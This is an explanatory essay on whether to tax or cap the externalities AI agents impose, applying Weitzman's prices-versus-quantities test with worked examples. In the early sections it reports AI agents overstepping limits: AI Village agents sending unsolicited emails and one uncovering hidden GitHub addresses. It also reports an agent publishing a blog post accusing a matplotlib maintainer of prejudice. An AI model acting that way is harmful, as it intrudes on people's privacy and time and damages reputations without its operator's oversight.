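# Pricing or Capping the Harms of AI Agents When the Harms Are Uncertain

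## What AI agents cost other people, and the ways to limit it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as sending messages or calling websites, with little human supervision. Its operator, the person or firm that runs it and benefits from what it does, gives it a goal and tools and lets it choose the steps. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey of what agents may do to markets, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give the example of Google's Deep Research, which searches the web, evaluates the results, searches again and produces a report without a person approving each step. Agents can also write to strangers, submit code and job applications, publish web pages and fetch thousands of other people's pages.

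Much of what AI agents do imposes costs on other people. When an agent sends a stranger a message, its operator pays for the computing but not for the time the stranger spends reading. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than the one who chose it. The economist Arthur Pigou, whose analysis dates from 1920, used factory smoke as an example. The remedy named after him is a tax that makes the polluter pay for the harm, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to AI. Governments, platforms and website owners can also limit the amount of an activity, forbid it, or combine a limit with a charge. Choosing among these options is hard when nobody knows how large the harm is, which is the case for most agent activity.

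Junk mail created a similar externality before AI, but agents make sending much easier. A tailored cover letter used to take an evening to write, which limited how many each applicant sent. When software writes the letter for almost nothing, each applicant benefits from sending many, and employers spend more time screening and make worse choices, as Shahidi and colleagues point out.

Research on whole economies of AI agents gives two reasons why the harm could grow. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) stresses that software making thousands of decisions in an instant often leaves no time for a person to step in, so limits have to be in place beforehand. It cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading programs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) stresses that many firms may run the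 same agent. Its copies will tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors add up, whereas human errors would partly cancel out. Both papers survey possibilities and do not measure damage. The cases below are smaller and easier to analyze.

### Three harms, and what to count

In December 2025 the group AI Digest gave ten agents in its public experiment, the AI Village, a holiday goal: do as many acts of kindness as possible, and get confirmation that people appreciated them. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers who had not asked for any. One agent worked out how to find addresses that people had hidden on their profiles at GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied with one word: "Stop." On December 26 the operator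 forbade email to anyone who had not written first, and within the hour forbade GitHub contributions and comments as well. (A language model wrote the day-by-day story, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. The programmer Simon Willison separately documented emails to the software engineer Rob Pike and to the Carpentries, an educational charity.)

The natural unit here is one unsolicited message, or one submission that somebody has to review. It is easy to count, but its effect varies. The owner of a chair-caning business, for example, replied warmly to the email she received.

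Misleading content is harder to count. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) recounts, a GitHub account apparently run by an agent offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, closed the submission because the project requires a human in the loop for new code. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The operator later came forward anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement that nobody reviewed the post before it went up and that supervision consisted of "five to ten word replies". He cannot verify this, and estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an agent.

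About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked straight to its blog. He thinks this happened because checking a claim takes far more work than making one. Pricing or capping this harm requires a unit. Published posts are easy to count, but a post that nobody reads does little harm. The number of misled readers would be a closer measure of the damage, but nobody can count them.

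Servers log every request, which seems to make crowding of shared servers relatively easy to track, but computing work or data sent would be a better unit than requests. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, slides from the foundation that runs Wikipedia, reports that bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Servers keep ready-made copies of popular pages, and sending a copy takes little work. A crawler that goes through every page asks for many that no one has opened lately, and the central servers must assemble those afresh. If the two percentages described the same traffic, a bot's page view would account for about three and a half times as much of the expensive traffic as a person's. *Mining the commons* reports that the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads from Wikimedia's projects has risen 50% since January 2024. Many of these bots are plain crawlers that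 follow a list, but an agent that reads the web for its operator sends the same kind of request.

### Where two lines cross

How much of an activity is worth having depends on two quantities. Marginal private gain is what one more unit is worth to its operator, after subtracting the operator's own costs. Marginal damage is the harm one more unit does to others.

The two can lie far apart. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reprints a message whose text introduces its writer as an autonomous agent with a wallet of $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Success would have earned $5.25 for the whole day's activity, of which this email was one part. A few minutes of a security expert's attention cost more than that. (The operator may of course have valued the experiment for its own sake, which nobody outside can see.)

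Suppose operators send their most promising messages first, so each further message is worth a little less to them, and a message does more harm the fuller inboxes already are.

| Messages already sent that day | Operators' gain from the next one | Harm to others from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| 2,000 | 8 cents | 4 cents |
| 4,000 | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| 6,000 | 4 cents | 8 cents |
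| 8,000 | 2 cents | 10 cents |
| 10,000 | 0 cents | 12 cents |

On a graph, the gain from each additional message slopes down and the harm slopes up, and the two lines cross at 4,000 messages a day and 6 cents. Beyond that point each message does more harm than good, but the harm falls on other people, so operators keep sending until 10,000, where another message is worth nothing to them. Compared with sending no messages, 4,000 leave everyone together $160 a day better off, and 10,000 leave them $200 a day worse off. With these numbers, even a complete ban is better than no rule, though it gives up the $160 gain.

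### Charges, caps and the rules in between

A price, also called a tax, charge or fee, sets what an operator pays per unit of activity and lets the amount of activity vary. The internet company Cloudflare lets website owners charge agents for each page they fetch, which Shahidi and colleagues see as an application of Pigou's logic. Wikimedia's paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are also charges, although *Mining the commons* raises the concern that they come close to fencing off a shared resource.

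The unit a tax is charged on matters as much as its rate. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on data-centre electricity, on carbon emissions, on the computing operations a company uses, and on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and sell their output. A token tax would charge more for a long, useful report than for a short, defamatory post, even though the post does more harm.

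A total cap limits the combined activity of all operators. A per-account limit applies to each user or account, so the total can grow with the number of accounts. At a hundred messages a day each, a thousand accounts can send 100,000. Shahidi and colleagues note that a person removed from a platform for spamming can open more accounts, which also defeats a per-account limit. A ban is a cap of zero on one kind of activity. The AI Village, for example, banned unsolicited email but let its agents answer people who wrote to them. A tradable permit is a right to one unit of a capped activity that its holder may sell. Mixed schemes combine a cap with a price, such as a free allowance followed by a fee.

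When the regulator, meaning whoever sets the rule, knows the harm and the value of each additional message, a tax and a cap on the total have the same result. Under a tax of 6 cents a message, operators send only the messages worth more than 6 cents to them, which brings the total to 4,000 a day. Under a cap of 4,000 a day with tradable permits, an operator whose message is worth 9 cents will buy a permit from one whose message is worth 3 cents. Trading continues until the permits cover the 4,000 most valuable messages, at a price of 6 cents each. The same messages are sent under both, so the harm is the same, but the tax collects $240 a day for the regulator, while free permits leave that value with whoever received them. Without trading, the cap still gives the right number of messages, but it may not let through the most valuable ones, for instance if it admits whichever arrive first.

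So the choice between a price and a cap turns on what the regulator does not know.

### What the regulator does not know

Suppose the regulator misjudges how harmful the activity is, and each message really does 4 cents more damage than the table shows. The lines then cross at 2,000 messages. A tax of 6 cents and a cap of 4,000 messages both still lead to 4,000, because operators respond to their own gain and to the rule, and neither has changed. Either way, operators send 2,000 messages too many. Not knowing the size of the harm is therefore a serious problem for both rules, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer either one. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) quotes the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who wrote in 1971 that it is "usually not easy to obtain a reasonable estimate" of marginal damage in money. They were not thinking of harms like van Rossum's lost minutes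 or Shambaugh's damaged reputation, but these are no easier to value than the effects of smoke.

The tax and the cap lead to different results when regulators misjudge how much operators gain. Suppose the whole gain line is 4 cents higher, so that the first message is worth 14 cents instead of 10, perhaps because a better model has made agents more persuasive. The lines now cross at 6,000 messages. Operators send 8,000 under the 6-cent tax, which is too many, and 4,000 under the cap, which is too few. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that which error is worse depends on how steep the two lines are. Regulators have good reason to expect such mistakes. The operator behind the post about Shambaugh described the project as "a kind of social experiment", and there is no market price for satisfying that curiosity.

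The remaining unknown is who does the harm. The table treats every message sent at a given moment as equally harmful, and Kang observes that when all users do the same harm per unit, a regulator can do no better than Pigou's tax. But real senders do different amounts of harm. Suppose a clinic's agent sends appointment reminders, which harm nobody, and a fraudster's agent sends just as many messages that do 12 cents of harm each. The average harm is 6 cents. If a reminder is worth 8 cents to the clinic and a fraudulent message is worth 3 cents to the fraudster, a 6-cent tax stops the fraud and lets the reminders continue. If the two values are swapped, the same tax stops the reminders but not the fraud. A regulator may know exactly the average harm, and how much the activity is worth across all users, and still not know which of these cases it faces. Kang models a regulator with this gap in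 its knowledge.

A regulator may also be unable to find an agent's operator. Hadfield and Koh observe that people have legal names and birth records and firms have registrations, but no comparable system exists for AI agents. The operator in the Shambaugh case had switched among several models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Hadfield and Koh consider registering every agent that makes contracts or transactions to an identified person or firm that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. One difficulty they see is that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or control, and an operator whose standing instruction is "you respond, dont ask me" has foreseen very little of what the agent will do. They also consider treating an agent somewhat like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could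 seize.

Until something like that exists, there is no reliable way to know whom to tax, and a per-account limit treats one operator with a thousand accounts the same as a thousand separate operators. A website that caps its total requests per second avoids both problems, but it will turn away human readers along with the agents.

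## Weitzman's test for choosing between a tax and a cap

When messages turned out to be worth more than expected, the 6-cent tax and the cap of 4,000 each missed the ideal volume by 2,000 messages. The two mistakes caused equal losses because, in that example, the harm rises as steeply as the gain falls. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out what happens when the slopes differ, and economists still start from his result when they compare a tax with a cap.

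Weitzman wrote about a planner who wants more of something good, and he handled pollution by treating clean air as the good. Messages can be treated the same way. The good is then a message that operators do not send, its cost is the gain they give up, and its benefit is the harm that other people avoid.

Weitzman also rejected the common argument that a regulator needs to know less to set a tax than to set a cap. The regulator has to know where the two lines cross to set the right price, and that point also gives the right quantity. Any advantage of one rule over the other therefore has to come from what happens after the regulator gets something wrong.

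### From two sloping lines to a formula

The regulator has to announce a tax or a cap before it knows what messages will be worth to operators. When operators send q million messages a day, it expects the next message to bring its operator 10 − cq cents and do 2 + bq cents of harm. With each further million messages a day, the expected gain from the next message falls by c cents and the expected harm rises by b cents. The two are equal at some volume q*, where each is p* cents. The best cap is q*. The best tax is p* cents per message, because operators who face it will send q* million messages a day if the forecast is right.

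Suppose the whole gain line turns out to be u cents higher than forecast. Under the cap, operators still send q*. Under the tax, they keep sending until the next message is worth only p* to them, which takes another u/c million messages. If u is 2 and c is 1, they send 2 million more.

The tax and the cap differ only in those extra messages, so the comparison comes down to whether they are worth sending. The first of them brings its operator p* + u cents and the last brings p*, which makes the average p* + u/2. The first does p* cents of harm and the last does p* + bu/c, which makes the average p* + bu/(2c). Subtracting the average harm from the average gain and multiplying by the number of extra messages, u/c, leaves

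u²/(2c) − bu²/(2c²).

When the surprise is negative, the tax holds back messages that the cap would have let through, but the expression is the same because u is squared.

The regulator does not know u, but it may know how large such surprises tend to be. The variance, σ², is the average of the squared surprises. Putting it in place of u² gives Weitzman's coefficient, the expected gain from using the best tax instead of the best cap:

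Δ = σ²/(2c) − bσ²/(2c²) = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

The term σ²/(2c) is the value of flexibility, because operators under a tax send more messages when messages are worth more and fewer when they are worth less. The term bσ²/(2c²) is the added harm from uneven volume. When each additional message does more harm than the last, the extra messages on a heavy day do more damage than the missing messages on a light day would have done. The tax is better if the gain line is steeper than the harm line, and the cap is better if the reverse is true. Larger surprises increase the difference between the two policies but don't change which is better.

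### Three versions of one example

Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 2 cents higher or 2 cents lower than expected, so σ² is 4. Gains are in cents per message and messages are in millions a day, so one unit of Δ is worth $10,000 a day. Each rule's value in the table is the operators' gain minus the harm to others, compared with a day with no messages.

| | Harm rises slowly (c = 1, b = 0.25) | Harm rises fast (c = 1, b = 3) | Gain line nearly flat (c = 0.1, b = 0.25) |
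|---|---|---|---|
| Best cap, millions of messages | 6.4 | 2 | 22.9 |
| Best tax, cents per message | 3.6 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Messages under the tax, millions | 4.4 or 8.4 | 0 or 4 | 2.9 or 42.9 |
| Average value per day under the cap | $256,000 | $80,000 | $914,000 |
| Average value per day under the tax | $271,000 | $40,000 | $614,000 |
| Δ | +1.5 | −4 | −30 |

Where harm rises slowly, the tax does better by $15,000 a day. If messages turn out to be worth 2 cents more, the ideal volume is 8 million. The tax leads to 8.4 million, while the cap keeps volume at 6.4 million. Where harm rises fast, the cap does better by $40,000 a day. The ideal volume in the same situation is only 2.5 million, which is closer to the cap of 2 million than to the 4 million that the tax lets through.

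Having either a tax or a cap matters much more than choosing the better of the two. In the case where harm rises fast, having no rule leaves everyone together about $1.24 million a day worse off than if nobody had sent a message, while either rule leaves them better off.

With a nearly flat gain line, the cap does better than the tax by $300,000 a day, even though the harm rises as slowly as it did when the tax did better. At a tax of 7.7 cents, operators send 42.9 million messages if each is worth 2 cents more than expected and 2.9 million if each is worth 2 cents less. Because so many messages are worth nearly the same, a small shift in their value changes whether most of them are worth sending.

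AI agents may well flatten the gain line in this way. A person who writes messages by hand has limited time and starts with the recipients most likely to answer, so the gain from each further message drops quickly. An operator can copy an agent, so the ten-millionth message costs about as much to produce as the first. If the recipients are interchangeable, like the addresses on a purchased list, each message also has about the same chance of succeeding. This is an inference from how agents work, and nobody has measured the slope. The line could stay steep because people who have already received ten such messages in a day may ignore the eleventh, and because computing becomes more expensive when demand is high.

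A trial could measure the slope c, because it determines how much a fee cuts volume. If c is 1, raising the charge by one cent cuts volume by a million messages a day, and if c is 0.1, it cuts volume by ten million. If operators already use all the computing capacity they can get, the gain line is so steep that a tax and a cap lead to almost the same volume. In that case, Weitzman advises choosing on other grounds, such as which rule is easier to run.

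### Why uncertainty about the harm drops out

The formula does not include the regulator's uncertainty about the harm. Suppose the harm line turns out to be v cents higher than expected. Each extra message that operators send under the tax then does v cents more damage, which adds vu/c to the cost of using the tax. But u is as likely to be negative as positive, and when it is negative, the tax prevents messages that would have done this additional damage. The two effects cancel on average as long as the surprise in the harm is unrelated to the surprise in the gain.

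Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, compared a pollution tax, a fixed limit for each firm and an auction of a fixed number of pollution rights. They came to the same conclusion, that uncertainty about the harm has "absolutely no effect" on the choice. As with the 6-cent tax and the cap of 4,000 messages, a mistake about the harm leaves the amount of pollution the same under all three.

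Misjudging the harm is still expensive. In the example with slowly rising harm, suppose the gain is as forecast but the harm line is 2 cents higher or lower than expected. The ideal volume is then 4.8 or 8 million messages. Operators send 6.4 million under either rule, so the loss compared with what a fully informed regulator could achieve averages $16,000 a day. That is slightly more than the $15,000 at stake in the choice between the tax and the cap. Research into how much harm agents do is therefore worth paying for, but it mostly helps a regulator set the level of a tax or cap.

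Adar and Griffin assume that the regulator cares about the average result. A regulator who judges each rule by its worst case may prefer a quantity limit, as in Kang's analysis.

### When gain and harm rise together

Weitzman assumed that surprises in cost and benefit are unrelated, since different unknowns usually lie behind them, and he put the other case in a footnote. If the surprises in gain and harm are related, Δ falls by their covariance divided by c:

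Δ = σ²(c − b)/(2c²) − covariance/c.

The covariance is the average product of the two surprises, and it is positive when they tend to go in the same direction. Under a tax, operators send more messages when those messages are worth more to them. If each message also does more harm at those times, volume rises when it should fall, or at least rise less.

In the example with slowly rising harm, suppose the harm line can also turn out 2 cents higher or lower than expected, and that it moves the same way as the gain line three times out of four. The correlation is then 0.5 and the covariance is 2. Δ falls from +1.5 to −0.5, so the tax goes from being $15,000 a day better than the cap to $5,000 a day worse. The two rules do equally well at a correlation of 0.375.

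In *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, Bennear (2024) recounts that economists mostly overlooked the footnote and took from Weitzman's article only that uncertainty about benefits is irrelevant. *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins 1996) showed that plausible amounts of correlation can turn a recommendation for a tax into one for a cap. Stavins found the opposite reversal less likely, and the example with fast-rising harm is consistent with this. The cap is better by 4 in that example. Even if gain and harm always moved in opposite directions, by 2 cents each, the covariance would be −4 and the tax would only do as well as the cap.

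Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, writes the corrected test compactly. The tax is better if 1 − 2λ is greater than b/c, where λ is the number of cents by which the harm tends to rise when the gain turns out to be one cent higher than expected. So if λ is more than one half, the cap is better however slowly the harm rises with volume. Without correlation, a tax is the textbook choice when the harm is the same for every message. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, compares a simple tax with schemes that combine permits and price controls, and finds that with correlation this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the tax to be the best policy.

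Whether better agents raise gain and harm together depends on what they get better at. A model that writes more convincing fraudulent emails brings the fraudster more money, and most of that money comes out of the victims' accounts, so the gain and the harm rise by almost the same amount. This alone would put λ near 1 and favour a cap. A model that is better at finding people who want to hear from the operator raises the gain and lowers the harm, which favours a tax. A fall in the price of computing makes every message more profitable but does not change the harm from each one, so it creates no correlation. These changes are likely to arrive together, and nobody has estimated which of them dominates. A regulator could get some evidence by checking whether complaints per message rise or fall after a new model comes out.

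Timing can also link the two. Karp cites Stavins's example of ozone pollution, which costs more to prevent on sunny days, when more people are also outdoors to breathe it. Something similar could happen on a website during a big news event, when agents have the most to gain from fetching its pages and the most people are reading them.

For climate policy, Karp goes further and calls positive correlation "the leading case, not a special case". If a new technology makes it cheaper to cut emissions, it will probably still be cheaper in ten years, so future emissions will be lower and a ton released today will do less damage. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, therefore argue that the size of the shift in each line matters as much as its slope. The argument applies only to harms that build up, which excludes most of the minutes people lose to reading and deleting messages.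 It could apply to people's trust in email, if trust erodes over years and each loss does more harm than the last. A lasting improvement in what agents can do for their operators would then also raise the harm from today's messages.

### Emergencies, uncertain slopes and many operators

Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft flights. If the authorities announced a price per flight, the airlines that can fly most cheaply would come forward, but nobody would know in advance how many flights they would offer. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so he thinks it better to order a number, even though an order will not pick out the cheapest aircraft. In the formula, b is very large around the number that the rescue needs.

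Weitzman makes the same point about the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. In such situations, he writes, it is not worthwhile to "fool around" with prices. AI agents can create similar thresholds. Suppose a volunteer can review twenty code submissions a day. Each submission up to the twentieth takes a few minutes of the volunteer's time, but beyond that, genuine contributions start to go unread.

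He also noticed that the formula is lopsided. In the example, with surprises of 2 cents and harm that rises by a quarter of a cent per million messages, the tax can beat the cap by at most $20,000 a day, whatever the slope of the gain line. The cap can beat the tax by any amount if the gain line is flat enough. He concluded that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer "the more conservative quantity mode". He based this on how bad a mistake could be, not on how likely the bad cases are, so a regulator with good evidence that harm rises slowly and the gain falls steeply has no reason to give up the tax because of it.

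Uncertainty about the gain slope also counts against the tax more directly. If operators may respond to a price more or less strongly than expected, the volume under a tax is harder to predict, and the formula's term for uneven volume grows. Suppose the response could be half or one and a half times the forecast, with equal probability. In the example with slowly rising harm, the tax's advantage shrinks from $15,000 to $13,750 a day. The effect is larger where the harm term is larger. Uncertainty about the harm slope drops out of the formula, just as uncertainty about the height of the harm line does.

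With many operators the tax does better, at least against a cap that gives each operator a fixed quota. A tax shifts the sending towards whoever gains most from it. If some operators have good days while others have bad ones, their ups and downs also offset each other in the total, so the volume hardly varies. Take the example with fast-rising harm, where the cap won by $40,000 a day, and divide the activity among 100 operators whose surprises are independent. The tax now wins by $19,400. (Letting operators trade their quotas removes the cap's handicap.)

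The result depends on the operators' surprises being largely independent. In the same example, the fixed quotas do better again once the correlation between operators is more than about a third. Weitzman expected the correlation to be close to one among producers that use similar technology, and AI agents may be an extreme case. His sulphur polluters had different furnaces. If thousands of AI operators run the same model, as Hadfield and Koh expect, a new version raises the gain for all of them in the same week, so in the test they would behave much like one very large operator.

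Karp extends the test to a few large firms that each know something about their own gains that the regulator does not. In his model the firms also suffer from the total pollution, as countries do in a climate agreement. Under a tax, a large firm pollutes a little less because it bears some of the harm itself. Under a cap with permits, it asks for fewer permits than it wants to keep the price down, so some permits go to firms that value them less. Wider differences between the firms strengthen the case for the tax if harm rises more slowly than the gain falls, and weaken it otherwise. These effects shrink as the number of firms grows, and with very many firms only the test with λ remains. That test should therefore suit a market of thousands of small senders better than a rule that applies to a handful of AI companies.

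### Where the test stops working

Weitzman's lines are straight, which he justified as a good approximation when surprises are small. Surprises about AI agents may not be small. If the surprise in the example with the nearly flat gain line is 3 cents instead of 2, a tax of 7.7 cents stops all messages when they are worth less than expected. The formula does not account for the fact that volume cannot fall below zero. It puts the cap's advantage at $675,000 a day, while adding up the gains and harms directly gives about $450,000. The cap is still better, but the formula's estimate of its advantage is unreliable. Karp notes a similar problem with a loose cap, which has no effect when operators want to send less than it allows.

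Weitzman assumes that a surprise moves the whole gain line up or down by the same amount. Adar and Griffin find that if surprises stretch the line instead, so that the uncertainty is larger where the costs are larger, the slopes and the variance no longer settle the choice, and the regulator needs to know how likely each size of surprise is. Gjerde, Grossman and Cole, in *Environmental Instrument Choice in a Nonlinear World*, use curved lines and let the uncertainty grow with the amount of pollution control, which they think fits the measured costs of cutting pollution better. Small changes in the variance can then change which instrument is best, whereas in Weitzman's formula they never do. A regulator who expects the harm to bend sharply should therefore use the formula to see which considerations matter, but not rely on the number it produces.

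The model covers a single period in which the rule is fixed. If a regulator could revise a tax or a cap continually, and operators responded at once, Weitzman's comparison would no longer matter, because neither rule would stay wrong for long. A platform that can change its fees overnight comes fairly close to this, unlike a legislature that revises a tax every few years. When harm accumulates, the choice also depends on how long surprises in the cost of reducing it last. *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate Over Price vs. Quantity* (Parsons and Taschini, 2011) reports that for greenhouse gases, temporary cost surprises favour a price and permanent ones favour a quantity limit. An improvement in AI models is usually permanent, since operators do not go back to worse ones.

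Weitzman compared only a single tax rate with a single quantity because both are simple to announce and understand. Kang points out that this comparison suits a regulator with a lot of information and few instruments, while many real regulators have little information and many instruments. When gain and harm are unrelated, a tax rate that rises with the total volume, following the expected harm line, would do better than a single rate or a single quantity. Karp calls this a "smart tax" but thinks it impractical when there are very many firms, because no firm knows the total when it decides how much to emit.

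The formula also assumes that operators pay the tax on every message they send or stay within the cap. But the quantity being taxed or capped can be hard to measure. Weitzman gives the example of pollution that seeps into the ground from open-pit mines. Nobody can measure how much escapes, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A tax is difficult to run when the regulator can check only whether something is present or absent. With AI agents, a mail provider can check whether a sender has registered much more easily than it can count the messages the same operator sends through other providers.

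Evasion can also change which rule does better. Suppose that half of the operators in the example with slowly rising harm hide from the regulator. Under the 3.6-cent tax, the honest half send 3.2 million messages and the hidden half send 5 million, for a total of 8.2 million instead of the intended 6.4 million. A cap of 6.4 million on declared messages has no effect, because the honest operators want to send only 5 million, and the total is 10 million. But if the receiving mail servers enforce the cap on everything that arrives, the total stays at 6.4 million.

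## The case for charging for agent activity

The slope test favours a tax only when harm rises more slowly than gain falls. Economists who favour charges think the test understates their case, because it assumes a cruder tax than regulators need to use and because many harms rise very slowly over the period a rule covers. They start from an older point, that operators know what their own activity is worth and regulators do not.

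### Letting operators choose what to cut

Under Pigou's tax, a factory owner pays for the harm that each additional unit of smoke does to others, but is free to decide how much smoke to cut and how.

Charging has an advantage when operators differ. Suppose every message does 4 cents of harm to others, however many are sent. The first message of the day is worth 12 cents to a recruiter and 6 cents to a shop, and for both, the value of the next message falls by one cent for every thousand sent. With no rule, the recruiter sends 12,000 messages and the shop sends 6,000. The regulator can charge both of them 4 cents a message or give each a quota of 5,000.

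| | Fee of 4 cents | Quota of 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's messages | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Shop's messages | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Operators' gain per day, before the fee | $740 | $650 |
| Harm to others per day | $400 | $400 |
| Gain minus harm | $340 | $250 |

Both rules let through 10,000 messages. Under the quotas, though, the shop sends 3,000 messages worth between 1 and 4 cents each, while the recruiter holds back 3,000 worth between 4 and 7 cents. The regulator could do as well as the fee by giving the recruiter 8,000 and the shop 2,000, but it would have to know both gain lines, and each operator has a reason to exaggerate. (Letting the two trade their quotas would also recover the lost $90.)

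The fee also lets useful activity grow when demand rises. If hiring picks up and every message becomes worth 4 cents more to the recruiter, the recruiter can send 12,000 messages a day instead of 8,000 without needing approval. The 4,000 extra messages are worth 6 cents each on average and do 4 cents of harm each, for a net gain to society of $80 a day. A quota of 8,000, even if it was exactly right the week before, would block those messages until the regulator raised it. The fee can stay the same because the harm from each message has not changed.

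In the example, the fee raises $400 a day, which is as much as the messages cost other people, so the regulator could in principle compensate the recipients in full. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* treats revenue as a separate reason to tax AI, because oversight needs steady funding. Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research at the US standards agency NIST in 2026, including up to $10 million for the government's AI standards centre, and it can change these sums every year. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for tobacco regulation. But unless a law earmarks the revenue from a fee on agents for the people harmed, none of it has to go to them.

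### A charge that follows the damage

Weitzman's tax charges the same rate for every message, even when each message does more harm than the last. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell 2002) argues that a cap can do better than the tax only because the rate is fixed. If the rate instead rises with volume so that it always equals the expected harm from the next message, operators stop where their gain from one more message equals that harm.

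In the earlier example with fast-rising harm, the next message does 2 + 3q cents of harm when operators send q million a day. If operators are charged 2 + 3q cents for that message, they send the ideal volume in both cases: 2.5 million messages when messages are worth more than expected and 1.5 million when they are worth less. This rising charge is worth $85,000 a day, compared with $80,000 for the best cap and $40,000 for the best single tax rate. In the example with the nearly flat gain line, where the single rate did worst, the rising charge is worth $971,000 and the cap $914,000.

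Kaplow and Shavell point out that a cap is a schedule of charges that are zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it. If harm jumps at some volume of activity, the best schedule will look much like a cap. Otherwise, there is no reason to choose a schedule of that shape.

Weitzman was right that a regulator needs the same information to set a single rate as to set a cap. Setting a charge that rises with activity takes less information, because the regulator needs to know only how harm changes with activity, not what operators gain. This advantage is smaller for AI agents than it was for smokestacks, because harm is what regulators know least about, while they would learn a good deal about the gains from a trial fee.

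Kaplow and Shavell also reject the idea that uncertainty about the harm favours a quantity limit. A benevolent dictator who knew exactly what each operator gains but could only guess at the harm would choose the volume at which gain minus expected harm is largest. An operator who pays a charge equal to the expected harm chooses the same volume out of self-interest. If the harm turns out to be worse than expected, there will be too many messages, but the dictator would have allowed just as many.

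This proof assumes that surprises in gain and harm are unrelated, which Kaplow and Shavell think is usually true of pollution. It may well be false of agents, as when a new model makes fraud both more profitable and more damaging. The charge can still work, but it has to rise faster with volume, because high volume is then a sign that messages have become more harmful. In the example with slowly rising harm and a correlation of 0.5, the cap beat a single tax rate by $5,000 a day. The best schedule in that case rises by 1.5 cents per million messages instead of a quarter of a cent, and it beats the cap by $4,000. The best schedule gets steeper as the link between gain and harm gets closer, and it becomes a cap when the two rise cent for cent.

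Karp's practical objection was that no firm knows the total when it decides how much to emit, so it cannot know its rate. Kaplow and Shavell concede this, but they expect firms to learn to predict the rate within a few periods, as they predict next week's supply prices. Alternatively, the regulator could announce a rate each period based on the last period's volume. This should be easier with software than with power stations, because an agent can look up the current rate before every message. But it also creates a new risk that thousands of copies of the same agent will see a low rate and send at once, making the total overshoot before the rate can rise.

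The rate has to depend on the total number of messages from all senders, not on each sender's volume. If an account's thousandth message cost more than its first, an operator could open more accounts to avoid the higher rate.

Regulators also learn more from charges than from fixed quotas. If operators fill a quota, the regulator learns only that they wanted at least that much activity, but their response to a price shows how much the activity is worth to them. Kaplow and Shavell think this information accumulates over the decades that most pollution rules last.

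### Harm that builds up slowly

Some harms depend on what has accumulated over many years, as with carbon dioxide, the standard example. Newell and Pizer (2000) adapted Weitzman's test to such cases in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*. In their figures, people had added about 170 billion tons of carbon to the atmosphere and were adding 5 billion more a year. Emissions could be well above or below forecast in a given year without changing the total much, so the last ton of the year does almost the same damage as the first. A tax equal to that damage per ton is therefore close to right however much firms emit.

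The difference in slopes is enormous. A further billion tons in the air raises the yearly damage from the next ton by less than a tenth of a cent, while cutting emissions by a further billion tons raises the cost of the next cut by $160 a ton. Newell and Pizer's formula for a single year is

Δ = σ²(c − bΩ)/(2c²),

which is Weitzman's with b multiplied by Ω, a factor for how long the effects of a surprise last. Ω grows when the stock decays slowly, when the regulator cares more about the future and when cost surprises persist from year to year. With their climate figures it is about 25 in the first year. Even so, the damage line would have to be about 7,300 times steeper before a cap did as well as a tax in that year, or 360 times steeper if the policy stayed fixed for forty years. They estimate that a tax would be worth more than three times as much as a quantity limit in the first year.

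The spread of junk pages on the web is probably the closest match among the harms that agents do. Suppose a search index already contains 100 million junk pages, and the harm from one more is proportional to the number there. If agents add a million more than expected in a month, the harm from the next page rises by only 1%, so a fee set at the start of the month is still almost right at the end.

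But the match depends on the stock being old and large. Newell and Pizer find that a price is generally better when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, but they exclude cases in which the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow. The stock of carbon is 34 times its yearly flow. Agents have been writing web pages for only a few years and write more each year, so their stock may be no more than a year or two of output. Newell and Pizer also recommend a quantity limit now if there is a nearby threshold beyond which damage jumps. Weitzman's original test still applies to harms that do not build up, such as an afternoon that a volunteer spends rejecting bad code.

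### When knowing the harm is not enough

In Pigou's theory, a regulator only needs to know the harm from one more message to set the right charge. *Prices Versus Quantities Revisited* (DiPasquale, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the charge is expensive to run, if taxes distort the economy, or if it matters who ends up paying, the regulator also has to know how much people will change their behaviour. The Boston Fed's summary of the paper gives London's congestion charge as an example. In 1964 the Smeed Report on road pricing concentrated on the harm that traffic does. Over the next four decades the discussion shifted to how much traffic a charge would remove, because the system was so expensive to run that only a large reduction could justify it.

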